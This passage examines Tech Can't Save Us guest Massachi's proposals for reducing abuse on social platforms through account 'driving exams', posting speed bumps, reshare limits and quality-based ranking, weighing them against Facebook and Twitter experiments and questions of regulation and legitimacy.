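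Massachi has conceded one of the analogy's weaknesses. In the essay, he says a city must be "designed correctly from the beginning". When Jeff Wood, the host of The Overhead Wire's podcast, objected that the best cities grew without a plan, Massachi agreed that he had overdone the rhetoric and offered Brasília as an example of planning gone wrong. He added that platforms are easier to rebuild than cities, since Facebook could remove its share button tomorrow but Boston can't undo the Big Dig, its huge road tunnel project.

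Email may be a better precedent than cities. Massachi says the big email providers made spam manageable by, in effect, taxing bulk mail. They treat mass mailings as probable spam unless the sender uses a paid service they trust. He calls this a bad solution that works well enough. Email's history also makes him nervous about decentralised social networks. These run on a shared protocol that no single company can change, so protections against abuse are very hard to add later if the designers leave them out.

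### Driving exams and speed bumps

Massachi's first proposal is a "driving exam" for new accounts, which he called a bar mitzvah in the Harvard talk. A new account couldn't use the features that are easiest to abuse until its owner had put in some time and effort, perhaps by waiting, earning goodwill from other users, or doing a few things that are hard to automate. He expects that spammers could still pass the exam with three fake accounts, but that doing so with hundreds would be too much work.

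The second device, a "speed bump", applies to any account that uses a feature at a suspicious rate, for example by commenting on a thousand videos an hour. The platform locks the account out of that feature for a while, regardless of the comments' content. Both devices are forms of friction. Past some threshold, each repetition of an action should meet more friction than the last. The platform can delay the action, place it lower in other people's feeds or display it less attractively.

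Massachi gives the example of a person who posts in 400 groups an hour, each with tens of thousands of members. Even at 10,000 members per group, the posts could reach 4 million people an hour, minus any overlap. Suppose an account's first ten group posts of the day appear at once, the eleventh takes one minute, the twelfth takes two more minutes, and so on. (These and the other numbers in this example are illustrative.) The account could make 20 posts in the first hour, because the ten delays add up to 55 minutes and the next would run past the hour. In a full day it could make 63, compared with 9,600 at the old rate. The rule would not delay someone who posts in five groups a day.

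The spammer's obvious response is to open more accounts, and 153 would restore the old rate, so the speed bump has to be combined with the driving exam. If every new account required an hour of tasks, the spammer would have to spend 153 hours, and do so again whenever the platform removed the accounts, while a person who wanted one pseudonymous account would spend an hour. The exam isn't enough by itself either, because a single account that had passed it could still post in 400 groups an hour.

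Much depends on where a company sets the threshold. To choose a sensible one, it would need to know how many harmless accounts post more than ten times a day in groups, or more than fifty. Massachi doesn't give these figures.

### Heavy users, pseudonyms and the stakeholder trap

A speed bump would also slow down a volunteer who runs thirty tenants' groups, or a local flood-warning service. Massachi replies that it would inconvenience only a small fraction of people, and that it's a safety feature that implies no judgement of them. He also thinks that heavy users cause most of the serious harm online, and that some of them don't mean to. He told The Overhead Wire that the people who make the most sophisticated use of advertising tools are probably spammers and scammers, because they study the system for loopholes. He may well be right, but heavy users could cause most of the harm even if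 most of them are harmless, so a company would have to measure both how much of the harm comes from heavy users and what share of heavy users cause it.

In the podcast he sounded less attached to the lockout. He called the speed bump "a pretty bad analogy", since everyone hates speed bumps and the real ones slow every driver. With Wood, he imagined a car that could go over the limit but would turn an ugly colour until it slowed down. He also proposed that if a platform is 50 percent certain that someone is harassing people, it could make that person's next suspicious post 50 percent harder to send. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but unlike the posting limit, it can't be neutral about content, because estimating the chance of harassment or hate speech requires some judgement of what people are writing. Yet Massachi said in the same conversation that ideally there would be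 no need to look at content at all.

The respondent at the Harvard talk, a computer scientist who had worked at the White House, asked who would be left out if accounts had to qualify as mature. She gave the example of real-name rules, which have put some users in danger. Massachi shares the concern, and in the essay he defends pseudonyms for a gay teenager who isn't out to family and for a human rights activist under a repressive government. He told the respondent that an action that can be abused should get harder as a person repeats it, instead of being hard at the start.

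That works for speed bumps, but users face a driving exam at the start, so it has to be light, and a light exam deters fewer spammers. An activist whose opponents keep getting her accounts closed would also have to retake it for each new account, just as a spammer would.

Any such change will upset the people who benefit from the existing design. Massachi calls this the *stakeholder trap*. A platform closes a loophole, the people who used it lose reach and complain loudly, and the company backs down. He argues that the company should ignore these complaints, because reach that comes from spam is "theft, not an entitlement".

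He is right that a company can't fix anything if everyone who loses from a change can block it. But that justifies dismissing complaints only once the company knows that the complainers were spamming. A small publisher who followed the published rules and lost half her readers to a badly chosen threshold would complain in the same way. Massachi understands how people come to depend on a platform's features. He described page owners who say they have based their livelihoods on a feature, and compared them to suburban commuters who oppose the removal of a road. He didn't suggest a way to tell the fair complaints from the others.

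### Limiting reshares

Massachi would also phase out or severely limit shares, retweets and message forwarding. He told Brandeis University that sharing is "how a lie gets extreme velocity before the truth can catch up", and that it shows people material from sources they never chose to follow. One possible fix is to stop Twitter users from retweeting a retweet, so that a post could travel only one step beyond its author's followers. By 2024 he was complaining that posts which once went viral every two weeks now went "micro-viral all the time". The Berkman Klein Center's *Democracy, Social Media, and the World's Biggest Election Year* (2024) quotes him as saying that people share before they have digested what they read.

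The best-known test of a feed without reshares took place on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 consenting American users in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw no reshared posts, while the control group kept the usual feed. The group without reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably.

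These results support Massachi's claim about exposure, but they also show a drawback he doesn't discuss. Reshares carry real news as well as lies, and people who lose both may end up less informed. The null result on attitudes is evidence against a quick fix for polarisation, but it is little evidence for or against his argument about incentives. The experiment changed what some individuals saw while everyone else on Facebook went on resharing, so publishers had as much reason as before to write posts that people would share. Testing whether publishers would write differently would require removing the reshare button for everyone, or for a whole country.

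A smaller intervention on Twitter shows how hard it can be for a company to keep such a change. When an audience member at Harvard asked which platforms were already using these ideas, Massachi mentioned Twitter's prompt encouraging people to add a comment when they retweeted. He warned that he wasn't up to date on every platform, and Twitter had already dropped the prompt the previous December, after about two months. The company said sharing had fallen by 20 percent and many of the added comments were a single word.

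### Ranking by quality

Massachi traces the problems with engagement-based ranking to the growth figures that engineers see after each test. Engineers keep the changes that make people post more or stay longer, and after years of this the feed is very good at producing engagement. It also rewards people for being inflammatory, because outrage performs better than "wholesome things". He compares the result to a gravity well, with rules and moderators as barricades on the slope. People who profit from reaching the bottom will eventually find a way round them, and he thinks an integrity team should try to turn the well into a hill.

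Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, collected about ten tweets from each person's personalised feed and about ten from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and asked them questions about each tweet. Among political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm picked expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it picked.

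The gravity well is real, at least on Twitter in early 2023, but it is weaker than the metaphor suggests. More than half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were also angry. People had chosen to follow the accounts that posted them, and a change in ranking would not stop those accounts from posting angry tweets.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing how ranking affects people in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 volunteers used X (formerly Twitter) through a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt more than two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those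 who saw more felt colder by about as much.

This is the best support so far for the idea that reordering a feed can matter, and it contrasts with the null result on reshares. One likely reason for the difference is that the extension targeted hostile posts, whereas removing reshares also took out news and harmless material. But targeting hostile posts means judging what they say, so it falls outside integrity design as Massachi usually describes it. The effect may also fade after ten days.

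Massachi suggests ranking feeds by "quality, for example", but doesn't say who would define it. Users could define it through surveys. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feeds contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with the users' own politics. Users may not ask for what a democracy needs. A panel of experts or fact-checkers could define quality instead, but that would raise the arguments about censorship that Massachi hopes to avoid.

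Massachi's business case for accepting less engagement is that the loss is temporary. He argues that a platform full of bullying can look healthy on short-term figures until the better users have left and only "the bullies in the trolls" (as transcribed) remain. The Facebook and YouTube tests in the institute's workshop paper fit this argument, since better ranking lowered activity at first but had benefits later. However, these are a few favourable cases, and a manager whose results are due next month may not be able to wait two years.

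### Company power and the state

His other answer is that government can change what is profitable. When members of the Harvard audience asked whether a for-profit platform could ever have the right incentives, he said that changing them was part of the state's role, at least for "a social democrat or anything to the right of that". He compared the problem to pollution and to Standard Oil, the monopoly the US government broke up in 1911, and said that mostly political will was missing. He mentioned antitrust, public utilities and cooperatives as possible approaches without choosing between them. He was firmer about protecting whistleblowers, saying that Facebook and Google employees are afraid to speak out because the companies can see so much of their lives.

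In 2022, when he was running the institute, Massachi wouldn't take a position on US regulation, although in his December 2021 essay he had told the public to press companies directly or to persuade lawmakers and others to force them. In an edited version of Streetsblog California's *Talking Headways Podcast*, he says that society may need decades to adapt and "might have to have some new laws". He seems to have been open to regulation throughout, but careful about endorsing it while he represented an organisation that claimed not to campaign.

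In his August 2023 interview with IDDP, he said that companies hold power over people's lives and whole societies but leave the decisions to a group of lawyers and public-relations staff or to a few engineers. He argued that this power needs legitimacy. Either the company runs an open process that people can trust, or "it'll be wrested back by the state". This is both a warning and a demand for new law. He called for a wider range of perspectives but didn't say who would take part, or whether they could overrule the company.

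At Harvard he had already said that the social media city "is still a dictatorship" and that he would like it to be a democracy. He liked an audience member's suggestion that users could earn a role in governance as their accounts matured, but he noted that a fair vote is hard to hold when people can have several accounts.

The demand for legitimacy applies to integrity design as well. Massachi complained in the same talk that moderation offers no good way to appeal. If a platform delays a user's posts or lowers them in other people's feeds, she may never find out, which leaves her even less able to appeal than someone whose post disappears. The engineer who chose the threshold has exercised the kind of power Massachi was describing. An open process would have to cover those choices too, perhaps by publishing the limits, though spammers would then know exactly how far they could go.

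### What he has said about AI

Massachi made his clearest statement on AI in the same 2023 interview, when discussing content moderation. He expected companies to rely increasingly on AI to review posts in bulk. Attackers would also use it to get around the rules, and platforms would have to keep rewriting those rules in "a cat and mouse game". He saw a role for AI, but said "the solution can't be AI". Companies would still have to understand how their platforms encourage bad behaviour and rebuild them to encourage better behaviour.

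This is his argument about moderators applied to machines. Cheaper review weakens one part of it, because a company that can't hire enough people may be able to run enough software, but the part about incentives still stands. AI also makes his driving exam less effective, a connection he didn't make in the interview. The exam relies partly on tasks that are hard to automate, and AI agents can now do many things that a sign-up test could reasonably require of a person. A waiting period would be less vulnerable to AI.

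In March 2024, Massachi was a guest on the *Tech Can't Save Us* podcast episode "Democracy, Social Media, and the World's Biggest Election Year". The episode description lists deepfakes among the subjects but doesn't give his opinion of them. His known public statements don't address AI alignment (whether AI systems will reliably do what people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI.
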